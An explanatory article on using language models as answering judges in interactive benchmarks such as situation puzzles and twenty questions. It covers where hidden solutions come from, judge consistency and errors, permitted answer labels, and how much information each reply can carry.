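# Language models as judges in interactive evaluations: consistent answers, neutrality and fixed response formats

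## What a judge does in an interactive evaluation

An interactive evaluation is a test in which a language model starts with too little information to solve a problem and has to ask for the rest. Most tests of language models put everything the model needs into the prompt and are scored only on the answer. In an interactive evaluation, a second language model, the *answering judge*, often supplies the missing facts to the model being tested, the *player*. The judge can see the *hidden solution*, which may be a story, an image, a mathematical derivation or the name of a thing. It replies to the player's questions with one of a few *permitted answers*, such as yes, no or irrelevant. The player has a *turn budget*, a fixed number of questions and submissions. An *episode* is one run on one problem, from the first question to a correct answer or the end of the budget.

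The setting comes from a parlour game called a situation puzzle (also "lateral thinking puzzle" or "turtle soup"), in which a host tells a short, odd story and the players work out the explanation by asking yes-or-no questions. A good human host notices when a question is ambiguous, remembers the earlier answers and doesn't give hints through their reactions. A language model acting as host can fail at any of these, and its failures affect the player's score.

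### The protocol, step by step

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the player 20 rounds per puzzle. In each round, the player either asks a question or submits a full explanation. The judge answers a question with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". "Both" means the question has true and false parts, and "irrelevant" means it has no bearing on the causes in the story. The judge answers a submission with "correct" or "incorrect". If it is correct, the puzzle counts as solved and the episode ends. If it is incorrect, the player continues if any rounds remain.

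One of their puzzles asks why an idler called Ah Xing is delighted when a rude child knocks him over and taunts him outside a primary school as it lets out. In the hidden solution, the child demands to know which class he is in and threatens to fetch a big brother. Ah Xing is nearly 30 and is pleased to be mistaken for a pupil.

A short episode might go as follows, with questions invented for illustration. The player first asks whether Ah Xing was hurt in the fall, and the judge answers *irrelevant*. The player then asks whether he was hoping for a fight (*no*) and whether the child took him for something he is not (*yes*). On its fourth turn, the player submits that the child took Ah Xing for a teacher and he felt respected, which the judge marks *incorrect*. On the fifth, it asks a compound question: is Ah Xing an adult, and did the child treat him as one? The judge answers *both*, because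 the first half is true and the second is false. On the sixth, the player submits that the child mistook a grown man for a schoolboy and the man was flattered to look so young. The judge marks this *correct*, with 14 rounds left.

Yue and colleagues state the player's aim formally:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}=y^{*}(x)\}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(a_t)\le B$$

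Here π is the player's way of choosing its next action, x is a puzzle from the collection, y*(x) is its hidden solution, and ŷ is the answer the player submits when the episode ends. The term in brackets is 1 if ŷ matches y*(x) and 0 otherwise, so its average over puzzles is the chance of a correct answer. Each action a_t, whether a question or a submission, has a cost c(a_t), and the total cost over an episode's T rounds may not exceed the budget B. In the situation puzzles, every action has a cost of one round and B is 20.

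The judge has no symbol in this formula, but it affects the score in two ways. Its replies are nearly all the player has to go on when choosing the next action, and it decides whether ŷ matches y*(x). The formal description assumes a verifier that knows everything, but the experiments use Grok-4.1-fast, a commercial language model. The score is therefore the chance that a player satisfies this particular judge after relying on its replies for up to twenty rounds. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, reporting that the absolute scores shifted when they reran the tests with other judge models, though the ranking of players stayed broadly stable.

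The player also needs the judge's answers to solve the puzzles. When six models had to explain the puzzles from the story alone, none of them solved any. With 20 rounds, the best of the six, Gemini-3-flash, solved 30.4% and the weakest, Qwen3-max, solved 4.3%. (Newer models have since overtaken all six, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.) The collection has only 46 puzzles, so the two models solved 14 and 2 puzzles respectively, and one wrong verdict on a final answer changes a score by 2.2 percentage points.

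Yue and colleagues also use this format for 52 hard mathematics problems. The judge holds a reference derivation, and the player asks whether an intermediate claim is true. In a third task, the player rebuilds a web page from a deliberately incomplete description, asking yes-or-no questions about a target screenshot that only the judge can see.

### Where the format comes from

This line of work began with *LatEval* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to host 325 situation puzzles. The host could reply only yes, no or irrelevant, and each game was capped at 20 turns. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) introduced the Entity-Deduction Arena, a game of twenty questions about everyday things and celebrities. *TurtleBench* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) grew out of an online puzzle game in which people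 played and a language model judged. The players complained that its judgements were unreasonable, and the team made 1,532 of their guesses into a test for judges. *Weak-eval-Strong* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) released SPLAT, a set of 975 puzzles, and called the arrangement a "player-judge framework". *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced AR-Bench, which adds detective cases and a number-guessing game and allows 25 rounds. *What to Ask Next?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced TurtleSoup-Bench, which has 800 puzzles and a judge that also flags questions touching on a key clue. *Interactive Benchmarks* added "both" to the replies and extended the format to mathematics and web design.

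### Answering, checking and grading

The judge in this protocol answers questions and performs the *final-answer check*, which decides whether a submission matches the hidden solution. One model often does both, but the two tasks can be separated. In the Entity-Deduction Arena, a language model answers the questions, while an exact text match determines whether the player's message contains the entity's name and therefore wins the game. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a "checker" that vets each question before it reaches the answering judge, so that the player can ask only about the hidden object's physical properties.

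Answering doesn't always require a language model. In AR-Bench's number game, a simple function reports how many digits are right. Free-text questions about a story do need a language model, because they can't be predicted in advance.

Both jobs differ from what people usually mean by "LLM-as-a-judge", which is a *grading judge*, a language model that reads finished outputs and scores them or picks the better of two. A grading judge often has no reference answer and must work out for itself what a good one would look like. Chen and colleagues argue that such a judge normally has to be stronger than the models it grades, which is a problem when those models are the strongest available. An answering judge has the solution in front of it and only has to read, so by this argument the player can be more capable than the judge.

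The argument is right about knowledge, but reading is harder than it suggests. When Yu and colleagues gave nine models both the story and the solution and asked whether each human guess was correct, the best model, GPT-4o, was right 87.7% of the time without worked examples. A judge would do better on ordinary guesses, because the team had removed those that every model got right. Still, the models made their errors even though they could see the solution. Chen and colleagues' figures also support this, and they separate judging final answers from answering intermediate questions. Their judge, WizardLM-2, matched human verdicts on final answers in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the puzzle's difficulty. On intermediate questions it matched human replies in 84% to 90% of cases, clearly below the 93% to 94% agreement among humans. The sample for final answers is small (60 puzzles), but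 the result is a reason to measure the two jobs separately.

A newer benchmark, Ask2Decide, shows how much results can depend on the answers alone. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test whether a model planning delivery routes or staff rotas asks about facts missing from its records. An "operator" who knows those facts answers its questions, and a separate program checks every plan against the true conditions, so the check is the same whoever answers. On 22 tasks, 32.9% of the tested model's initial plans were unworkable when people played the operator, compared with 48.5% when an off-the-shelf language model did. After revisions the order reversed, to 7.6% with people and 6.1% with the language model. Tang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the operators' replies after a wrong plan. People left out the fact that would have corrected the plan in 43%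 of these replies, and the language model did so in 7%. The operators wrote free-form messages, so their answers could vary far more than those of a judge limited to four replies, and the effect would probably not be the same size for such a judge.

All of this assumes a written solution. In the experiments of *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), the answering model secretly picks its own target from ten candidates and must stick to it, so nothing outside the model determines what the correct reply would have been. A judge with a written solution can be just as wrong, but someone can check its replies against that solution.

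### Consistency, neutrality, reliability, validity

A judge is *consistent* if it gives the same answer to questions with the same meaning and its answers never contradict each other. A receptionist is inconsistent if they tell one caller that the clinic opens on Saturdays and the next that it is closed all weekend.

A reply is *neutral* if it conveys only what the rules allow and conveys the same information to every player. A *leak* is information that reaches the player outside the permitted answer. For example, a driving examiner may read the same neutral instructions to every candidate but leak information by raising an eyebrow when one of them is about to take the wrong turn.

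*Reliability* means getting the same verdict again, and *validity* means that the verdict correctly measures what it is supposed to measure. An oven thermometer that shows 180 degrees three times in a row is reliable, but its reading is valid only if the oven is at 180 degrees.

A judge's reliability and validity can differ in practice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, put each logged question from a game of twenty questions to their judge three times, with some randomness in the sampling. All three replies agreed on 91.9% to 95.6% of questions, depending on the judge model and the set of targets. This agreement measures reliability. To measure validity, they had a person label 300 questions without seeing the judge's replies, and the three judge models matched those labels on 91% to 96% of them. One question was whether a T-Rex is a living thing.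 Two of the models answered no, while the third model and the human labeller answered yes. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, though this question may be ambiguous, since a T-Rex is an animal but none is alive today.

Many benchmarks, including *Interactive Benchmarks*, run the judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output. This improves reliability but not validity. It also does not guarantee consistency, because a reworded question is a new input and may get a different answer.

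### What one wrong reply does to an episode

In the Ah Xing example, the judge might make a mistake on the third turn. The player asks whether the child took him for something he is not, and the judge replies *no* because it reads this as a question about mistaken identity between two particular people. A sensible player then drops the one idea that leads to the solution and asks about money, a bet or a grudge against the school. Even if the judge answers all of these questions correctly, the player cannot tell which reply is wrong if a later one hints at the truth and contradicts the earlier *no*.

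If a judge grades an essay or program wrongly, someone else can grade it again. Regrading the final submission is not enough when the judge answers the player's questions, because a wrong answer changes what the player writes next. Seeing what the player would have asked after a correct answer requires a new episode.

In one TurtleSoup-Bench puzzle, the narrator promises to bring help to coworkers stranded in the desert but fails, and they die. On turn 12 the player asked whether the broken promise had directly harmed the person it was made to, and the judge answered no. On turn 13 the player asked about an object being delivered or destroyed, which the judge's replies on turns 3 to 6 had already ruled out. Zhou and colleagues fault the player for returning to a dead end and the judge for a factual error. The transcript cannot show how the player would have done with a correct answer. The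 same model played both parts in their experiments, so a weak model's errors as judge added to its errors as player.

Small error rates also add up over an episode. Volunteers who checked the judge in the Entity-Deduction Arena found about 3% of its replies wrong. If errors are independent, about 46% of full-length episodes, which have 20 replies, would contain at least one wrong reply (1 − 0.97^20).

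Stronger judges can do much better on simple material. Huang and colleagues audited 1,669 of the judge's replies in their twenty-questions game and found an error rate of 0.1%. Of 111 episodes, 110 had no identifiable error, yet the player still failed in 72% of them. This suggests that the judge's errors did not cause the failures. But the audit covered only questions on which two reference models had agreed on a definite yes or no, so it left out the borderline cases where judges tend to disagree. In the same paper's medical task, the judge had to decide whether a free-text question matched an item in a clinical guideline, and a manual check of 200 replies found 7% clearly wrong.

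A judge can be less accurate for some players than for others, because players ask different questions and some are harder to answer correctly. In *LatEval*, human annotators found 98.4% of GPT-4's replies as judge correct when GPT-4 was also the player, but 90.1% when the player was Bloomchat-176B, a much weaker model, so the weaker player received less accurate information. Zhang and colleagues defend using a noisy judge on the grounds that every player faces the same one. That would protect the ranking of players, though not their absolute scores, if the judge were about equally accurate for all of them.

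## Fixing the hidden solution the judge answers from

A judge's reply is right or wrong only relative to a fixed solution, and the evaluation's designer has to decide where that solution comes from. There are four common sources. The judge can pick a secret without writing it down. It can receive only a name, such as "dog" or a celebrity's, and answer from general knowledge. It can have a written solution in its prompt. Or a program can hold the solution and compute each reply without a language model. This choice determines how many of the player's questions have a correct answer and whether anyone can check the replies afterwards.

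### Unwritten secrets

An unwritten secret is the easiest to set up, since the designer only has to tell the model to think of something, but it is also the least reliable. A chat model rereads the conversation each time it replies, and chat interfaces normally discard the private reasoning from earlier turns. If the model chose its secret in that reasoning, it can no longer see the choice when it answers the next question.

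*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* measures how often a model changes its target during a guessing game. The answering model picks a target from ten candidates, which are either numbers between 0 and 99 or named entities, and a second model asks the questions. After every answer, the researchers copy the conversation into a separate branch and ask the model which target it picked, so the extra question doesn't affect the game. The *drift rate* is the number of times the named target changes, divided by the number of turns.

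GPT-4o's target changed on 43% of turns when it was a number and on 23% when it was an entity. Across all the models, the rate ranged from 11% to 100%, with the highest from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which named a different number at every probe. Reasoning before each reply had no consistent effect. It raised DeepSeek-v3.1's rate from 38% to 54% for numbers but lowered it from 38% to 27% for entities.

These changes can be invisible in the transcript. Another language model checked GPT-4o's dialogues for contradictions and found none, although the target had changed at least once in every dialogue.

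Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a better model would not solve this. Suppose the secret is either 17 or 42, both fit the conversation so far (H), and the player asks whether it is above 30 (x). The correct reply is "no" for 17 and "yes" for 42. But a model without private storage draws its reply y from a distribution π(y | H, x), which depends only on the conversation and the question. Those are the same in both cases, so the distribution is too, and the model cannot be certain to reply "no" when the secret is 17 and "yes" when it is 42.

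The argument doesn't rule out a model that works out the same secret from the opening message on every turn. But every episode with that opening would then have the same answer, which defeats the purpose of a secret. The models in the drift experiments also failed to do this, even though most ran at temperature 0.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested four open-weight models as the host of a hangman game and as a patient with an undisclosed illness. After four turns, they split the conversation into copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the answers so far. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and no other candidate. The models passed in 2% to 26% of runs. When the software kept private notes for the model and put them back into the prompt each turn, the models passed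 in 76% to 100% of hangman runs and 18% to 96% of patient runs.

The remedy is to write the secret down. The designer may as well choose it too, so that every player faces the same problem.

One benchmark seems to show the opposite. In the Twenty Questions task of *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), the tested model picks a word from a list of 80 to 100 nouns, and a simple program asks up to 20 questions about it. The model loses as soon as one of its answers contradicts earlier ones. Some questions are traps, such as asking about a word that earlier answers have already excluded. Gemini 2.0 Pro still completed 95.5% of its games without a contradiction, and the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite versions completed 91.2% and 82.5%.

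The scores are high because the test is easier to pass. A model passes as long as at least one word on the list fits all its answers. It can do that by comparing the list with the conversation, without ever choosing a word, and it isn't penalized for switching words halfway. The task is therefore useful for measuring whether a model avoids contradicting itself, but it can't detect a change of secret word that causes no contradiction.

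If the model silently changes the hidden word during a game, a player who guesses the original word on turn 5 may get a "no". Two players who were supposed to face the same problem may also have been looking for different answers.

### Named entities

Telling the judge the name of the hidden entity fixes the solution. In the Entity-Deduction Arena, the judge is given an answer such as "dog" and relies on its training for everything else. A capable model has learned thousands of facts about dogs, so it can answer far more questions than any written description could cover.

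The weakness is that nobody has written those facts down. When the judge answers that a T-Rex is not a living thing, an annotator has to decide whether that is correct from their own understanding of the question. Answers about a celebrity's marriage or latest film also depend on when the judge's training data ends. Replacing the judge model replaces part of the solution too, so a judge ablation on such a game changes both.

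Badola and colleagues remove this uncertainty by giving every word a list of attributes that overrides general knowledge. In their prompt's example, if the list for "dog" lacks the attribute "pet", the model must answer no when asked whether its word is a type of pet, even though people usually consider dogs pets. The answer may be odd, but a program can check it. However, the player can only ask about attributes on the list.

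### Written solutions and two selection criteria

The judge of a situation puzzle needs a written solution, because general knowledge isn't enough to work out the explanation behind the story. Yue and colleagues used two criteria to cut a larger pool of puzzles down to 46. *Interaction Necessity* requires that the story leave out enough that a player has to ask questions to solve it. *Ambiguity Resolution* requires that the hidden explanation be detailed enough to determine the correct reply to a question and the correct verdict on a submission.

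They tested the first criterion with the question-free run, in which all six models scored 0%. This rules out the worst case, in which these models could recite or guess most of the solutions from the opening story. It leaves several other possibilities open:

- **A small rate of lucky guesses.** Zero successes in 46 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6% (0.937^46 ≈ 0.05). Qwen3-max's 4.3% with questions allowed is below that, so it is weak evidence that the questions helped the model at all.
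- **Repeated guessing.** The check allowed one submission, while a player in the real test can make up to 20 and learns each time that it was wrong. A fairer comparison would allow 20 submissions and no questions.
- **Partial memory.** A model may have seen a puzzle in training and fail to recall the solution from the story, but recognise it after two or three helpful replies.
- **Defective puzzles.** An arbitrary or badly written solution would also produce 0%. The best player solved 14 puzzles, so at least those are solvable. For a puzzle that no player solves, the scores can't distinguish a hard problem from a bad one.

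The result also applies only to those six models, so a new player needs its own check.

It also doesn't extend to the other tasks in the same benchmark. In the web-page task, players already scored well after a single round. Going from one round to 20 raised Grok-4.1-fast's score from 53.19 to 57.12 and Kimi-k2's only from 48.88 to 49.03. That score mostly measures the ability to build a web page from a description.

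Yue and colleagues report no comparable test for Ambiguity Resolution. This criterion matters more for the judge, since a judge can't find an answer in a text that doesn't contain it.

### What happens when the solution has a gap

The Ah Xing puzzle shows how easily a solution can leave gaps. Its solution contains little more than the child's question about his class, the threat of a big brother, Ah Xing's age and his pleasure at passing for a pupil. A player might reasonably ask the following five questions, which are invented for illustration.

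| Question | Correct reply | Basis in the solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is Ah Xing an adult? | yes | He is nearly 30. |
| Did the child threaten him? | yes | The child mentions a big brother. |
| Did the child take him for a teacher? | no | The child took him for a pupil. |
| Was he dressed like a pupil? | undetermined | Nothing about clothes. |
| Did the child get a good look at his face? | undetermined | Nothing about what the child saw. |

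The judge has to reply to the last two anyway. For the question about clothes, "no" is plausible because few men close to 30 dress like schoolchildren. "Yes" is also plausible because it would explain the child's mistake. "Irrelevant" is defensible, but the player may conclude that Ah Xing's appearance doesn't matter, when it is the point of the story. These replies lead the player to different guesses, and an annotator who has only the solution couldn't mark any of them wrong.

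Adding one sentence to the solution would settle both questions: *Ah Xing was wearing ordinary adult clothes, and the child looked him straight in the face before speaking.* Any judge that reads carefully would then answer "no" and "yes". A rule for questions the text leaves open (see the next section) makes the replies more uniform but doesn't add the missing facts.

In a transcript that Yue and colleagues published, the puzzle is about three brothers who share a bed. The player asks whether the eldest had started rolling over onto the narrator in his sleep, and the judge answers "no". The solution describes who slept on which side but includes nothing about anyone rolling over. The answer was a reasonable guess and probably did no harm, since it closed off a false lead, but another judge could just as reasonably have answered "irrelevant".

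Some designers deliberately have the judge invent missing details. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a player diagnoses a patient by asking questions and ordering tests, and a judge holds the full case file. If the player asks for something that isn't in the file, the judge makes up a realistic finding that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as invented. This makes sense because a reply of "not in the file" would reveal that the real doctors never ordered that test.

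But invented findings have their own bias. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had language models generate results for laboratory tests from real hospital admissions. They then measured how well a classifier trained on real records could identify the disease from the real results and from the generated ones. Results generated from a prompt alone kept 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal in the real results, depending on the model and the classifier.

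The errors also tended to make patients look more typical of their disease. When a patient's real result was normal but the disease usually makes it abnormal, a 32-billion-parameter model that knew the diagnosis and the patient's history returned the typical abnormal result 61% of the time. In an exploratory analysis of 175 cases where laboratory tests matter most, a player had the right disease among its top five more often with the invented results than with the real ones, by 8 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues used only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do better.

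If judges in situation puzzles have the same tendency, it would do more harm there, because these puzzles usually depend on something atypical. A judge that fills gaps with whatever is normal would steer players away from it.

No text can answer every question, but a designer can find most of the important gaps in advance. One way is to run a few trial players, collect the questions that the solution doesn't settle, and add a sentence for each one that bears on the story. This has to happen before any scored run, or different players will face different solutions.

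### Programs as judges

When a program computes the replies, the gap problem largely disappears, because the program accepts only questions it can answer. In the number-guessing task of AR-Bench, the secret is one of 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeated digit. The player proposes a number, and a function counts how many of its digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the secret. If the secret is 4271 and the player proposes 4127, the reply is one digit in place and three misplaced. The same guess always gets the same reply, and anyone can recompute it.

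*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to 322 problems from programming contests. The tested model writes a program that acts as the player. A second program, the *interactor*, holds the hidden data, answers queries in a fixed format and enforces the query limit. Its reply is r = J(x, τ, q), where x is the hidden data, τ is the exchange so far and q is the current query.

In most such problems, x is fixed before the first query. Some contest rules allow an *adaptive* interactor, which may choose the hidden value later, as long as at least one value still fits every reply. A language model's secret can drift in a similar way, but the problem statement announces that the interactor is adaptive, and the program works out exactly which values remain possible. In Li and colleagues' published example, the interactor always makes the choice that leaves the most values possible,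 so that players gain nothing from luck.

Programs can still be wrong. Li and colleagues had language models draft the interactors. To pass testing, each interactor had to reproduce the official verdict on 30 contest submissions, 15 accepted and 15 rejected, and reject 15 more that the team had deliberately altered to fail. After three rounds of corrections, 31 tasks still needed human experts.

One of these tasks hides a list of whole numbers from 1 to 4. The player names three positions and learns the area of the triangle whose side lengths are the numbers at those positions, or 0 if no such triangle exists. The player must then report the list or say that it can't be determined. The lists 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 1, 4 give the same reply to every query, so "can't be determined" is the correct answer for both. The draft interactor rejected that answer. Such a bug affects every player who gives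 the same correct answer, but an expert can find it in the code, fix it once and rerun the test.

A program is the better judge if the designer can fix the form of the questions in advance, as a number, a set of positions or an attribute from a list. Only free-text questions need a language model. In AR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues use Llama-3.1-405B to answer free-text questions about the situation puzzles and to play the suspects in the detective cases.

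A judge can also combine a language model with a program. The model only matches the player's question to an item on a list, and the program looks up the answer. This leaves the model less room to invent answers, but it can still match questions incorrectly, as sometimes happened in Huang and colleagues' medical task.

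## Choosing the permitted answers and the rules for using them

Even when the judge has a detailed solution, its answers depend on which ones the designer permits. The judge has to choose from this fixed list for every question, including questions that are vague, compound or badly formed. If the list is short, the judge has to give the same answer in different situations, but adding answers creates more distinctions that it can get wrong.

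### The answer lists in use

| Permitted answers | Evaluation | What the extra labels are for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes, no | *Interactive Benchmarks*, web pages | (none) |
| yes, no, maybe | Entity-Deduction Arena, things | Properties that vary from one example to another |
| yes, no, dunno | Entity-Deduction Arena, celebrities | Facts the judge doesn't know |
| yes, no, irrelevant | LatEval | Questions that don't bear on the solution |
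| yes, no, unknown | TurtleSoup-Bench | Questions that the solution doesn't settle |
| yes, no, both, irrelevant | *Interactive Benchmarks*, puzzles and mathematics | Questions that are partly true, and questions that don't matter |

A judge that can answer only yes or no has to treat every question as if it had one clear answer. In a web-page episode that Yue and colleagues published, the player asks whether it should change the background from light gray to white, and the judge answers "no". The background could still need to stay gray or become a third colour, and the player moves on to the navigation bar without finding out which.

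In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) study the game of twenty questions with strictly binary answers and assume that each question has exactly one answer for each item. This assumption can fail for an item such as "Titanic", which could mean the ship or a DVD of the film. If the player asks whether it is bigger than a house, the answer is yes for the ship and no for the DVD. A judge limited to yes and no has to pick one reading without telling the player. Answering "maybe" or "both" would warn the player that something is wrong, but not what it is. It is better to write "the ocean liner Titanic" in the solution, which removes the ambiguity for every question.

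"Maybe" has a different main use in the Entity-Deduction Arena. Zhang and colleagues added it because many things come in several forms. Some chopsticks are metal and some aren't, so neither "yes" nor "no" is right when a player asks whether they are made of metal. About 20% of the replies about things were "maybe". But nobody has defined how much variation justifies a "maybe". In one published game where the hidden entity is a printer, the judge answers "maybe" when asked whether the entity is used for communication. In two other games about a printer, the judge answers "no" to nearly the same question.

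The answer "dunno" describes the judge's information, not the entity. Zhang and colleagues give the example of whether a celebrity smokes, which has a true answer that the judge may not have. Their prompt allows "dunno" only when neither yes nor no would do. Fewer than 1% of the replies about celebrities used it, so players guessing celebrities effectively had a yes/no judge.

The reply "irrelevant" saves players from chasing side details, but it can cover too many kinds of question. In a LatEval puzzle, a riverboat capsizes because a snake drops onto the deck and the passengers all rush to the other side. One player asked what had happened, how many people were in the boat, and whether anyone wore a life jacket. The judge answered "irrelevant" all three times. The first two aren't yes-or-no questions, while the third is a valid question about a detail that doesn't matter. The player couldn't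 tell whether to reword its question or drop the topic. A separate reply such as "not a yes-or-no question" would make this clear without revealing anything about the solution. In the Entity-Deduction Arena, the judge must instead answer "no" to any request for the answer itself, and a player could mistake that "no" for a factual answer.

"Both" helps only if the judge uses it. In the puzzle about three brothers who share a bed, the narrator kills his eldest brother because he can no longer sleep without someone on each side of him. On turn 13, the player asks whether he did it because he was used to sleeping in the middle and it had become too cold. Only the first half is right, and the judge answers "no". Two turns later, the player asks about the sleeping habit alone and gets a "yes". The "no" is defensible because the statement as a whole is false. But Yue and colleagues define "both"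 as the reply for this kind of mixture, and with it the player would have learned sooner that part of the idea was right. Neither "both" nor "irrelevant" appears in that transcript, even though the player also asks whether the bed was a physical piece of furniture.

The answer "unknown" combines two replies that human players often keep separate. Zhou and colleagues describe the parlour game as having four answers, "yes", "no", "unknown" and "irrelevant". Their benchmark merges the last two on the grounds that neither helps to solve the puzzle. That is reasonable if the solution is complete, but players then can't distinguish a topic they can safely abandon ("irrelevant") from one they might sensibly keep open ("unknown").

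### The TurtleSoup-Bench judge prompt

The prompt that Zhou and colleagues give their judge is one of the more detailed sets of rules in this literature. The judge sees the opening story and the full solution, and it must use nothing else:

- It answers "yes" if the texts state what the player suggests, or if it follows from them by direct and necessary inference.
- It answers "no" if the suggestion contradicts the texts, or if the same kind of inference shows that it is false.
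- It answers "unknown" if the texts don't mention the suggestion and no such inference settles it, or if an answer would need outside common sense or assumptions.
- It gives only the label, with no explanation, reasoning or hint.

One of their puzzles shows how the rules work. A man comes home and finds a woman with a handgun who threatens to kill him. In the solution, the man is a drama critic who once wrote that a male actor was unconvincing as a murderer. The actor has disguised himself as a woman and hidden in the critic's house. If the critic believes the threat, the actor has proved that he can act. The five questions below are invented.

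| Question | Reply | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the person with the gun a man? | yes | The solution states it. |
| Did the critic's work lead to the threat? | yes | It follows from the review and the actor's aim. |
| Does the person want to kill him? | no | The solution contradicts it. |
| Is the gun loaded? | unknown | Any answer needs an assumption about what the actor would bring. |
| Did the review hurt the actor's pride? | unknown, or perhaps yes | His feelings are not in the text, but his behaviour suggests them. |

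The last question is difficult. Most people would answer "yes", because the actor has gone to great trouble to prove the critic wrong. But hurt pride is likely, not certain, since he could have taken the review as a challenge and enjoyed it. Under the strict rule the answer is "unknown", which may lead the player to give up on the motive that explains the whole scene.

Judges make mistakes on both sides of this boundary. In a story from TurtleBench, the narrator "absent-mindedly" gets into a lift to go to school after his mother urges him to leave. A player guessed that the narrator didn't like going to school, and OpenAI's o1-preview accepted the guess because of that one word. Yu and colleagues count this as an error, since a child can be absent-minded for many reasons.

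Zhou and colleagues report the opposite case. A grandmother promises the narrator all her property but leaves the narrator nothing in her will. The real inheritance is a rare stamp on the envelope, a gift that only the narrator, a stamp enthusiast, would understand. A player asked whether the grandmother had meant the narrator to discover it, and the judge answered "unknown". Zhou and colleagues call this answer distorted and say the judge missed her intention. But a judge that took "necessary inference" literally could reasonably have answered the same way.

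The phrase therefore isn't precise enough on its own. A designer can tell the judge to answer by what must be true given the text or by what a careful reader would conclude from it. The second standard is closer to how people host these games, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion. With either standard, a few worked borderline cases in the prompt would probably help more than a longer definition. Two worked examples slightly improved the verdicts of most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested.

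The prompt also differs from Zhou and colleagues' description of their judge. They write that irrelevant questions get "unknown", but the prompt contains no such rule. For example, the story includes the fact that the critic had just come home, which has no bearing on the solution. If the player asks whether this happened, the prompt requires "yes" but the description implies "unknown", so anyone who rebuilds the judge from the description will get a different test.

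### When "incorrect" and "unknown" are hard to separate

Yu and colleagues found that people also struggle to tell false guesses from undetermined ones. They first sorted players' guesses into correct, incorrect and unknown, the three verdicts the judge in their online game used, but in many cases the annotators couldn't decide between the last two. For example, Yu and colleagues considered both labels reasonable for the guess that a man kept the turtle in the original turtle-soup story. They merged "unknown" into "incorrect" to make the annotations stable. They also discarded guesses too vague to judge, such as the guess that a man did "something" to his wife's best friend.

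Merging false and undetermined guesses makes sense for their purpose, which is to test models on one guess at a time, because nobody uses the verdicts to choose the next question. But their accuracy figures then can't show how well a model separates the two.

In an interactive evaluation, the same merger would turn missing information into false information. If a player asks whether the actor's gun is loaded and the judge must answer "no" to any question the solution leaves open, the player concludes that the gun is empty. That isn't in the solution, though it happens to help in this puzzle because it suggests that the threat isn't real. In another puzzle, the same kind of reply could lead the player to reject the right idea. A live judge also can't discard vague questions, because the player is waiting for a reply.

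A designer can keep "unknown" as a permitted answer and handle disagreements about it during the audit. If careful annotators split between "no" and "unknown" on a question, auditors can accept either reply and report how often such splits occurred. A high rate would suggest that the solution needs more detail.

### How much information a reply can carry

The length of the list sets an upper limit on what the player can learn. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the judge gives label i with probability p_i, the average information in a reply is at most its entropy:

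$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2 p_i\le\log_2 k$$

The entropy of a reply reaches its maximum, log₂ k bits, only if all k labels are equally likely. Over 20 turns, the maximum is 20 bits with two labels, 31.7 with three and 40 with four. In principle, 20 bits are enough to single out one item from about a million, and 40 bits one from about a trillion. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, a round spent on a submission provides at most one bit. In TurtleSoup-Bench, the key-clue flag increases the number of possible replies from three to six, which raises the maximum to 2.58 bits a turn.

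Real replies carry much less, because players mostly guess wrong. Suppose that 70% of the replies are "no", 25% are "yes" and 5% are "irrelevant". The entropy is then

$$0.70\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.70}+0.25\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.25}+0.05\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.05}\approx 0.36+0.50+0.22=1.08\text{ bits}$$

Twenty such replies carry at most 21.5 bits, about two-thirds of the maximum for three labels. If the judge answered "no" instead of "irrelevant", the split would be 75/25 and each reply would carry 0.81 bits, so the rare third label adds about a quarter of a bit per turn. These figures overstate what the player learns, because a question whose answer the player could have worked out adds nothing and judge errors reduce the total further.

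The mix of labels varies widely. In a 30-turn game that Zhou and colleagues published, the judge answered "yes" 14 times, "no" 11 times and "unknown" 5 times, or 1.47 bits per reply. One transcript is too little to generalise from, but it shows that good questions can come close to the limit of 1.58 bits for three labels.

Adding "both" as a permitted answer can make compound questions more informative than simple ones. Suppose a question has two independent parts, each equally likely to be true or false. If the judge can answer only "yes" or "no", it answers "yes" when both parts are true and "no" otherwise, so the answer carries 0.81 bits, less than the 1 bit from asking about one part alone. If the judge can also answer "both" when one part is true and the other is false, the probabilities are a quarter for "yes", a quarter for "no" and a half for "both", and the answer carries 1.5 bits.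 A player that notices this can gain by asking compound questions. A designer who wants to measure how well a player chooses single questions should therefore instruct the judge to reject compound ones.

Cui and colleagues prove that a player that can ask any question needs exactly k questions to identify one of 2^k possible items if it always splits the remaining items in half, and that no strategy can guarantee fewer. With 128 items the minimum is 7 questions, but their best method needed 11.8 in the worst case with GPT-4.1 and 10.8 with Qwen 2.5 72B.

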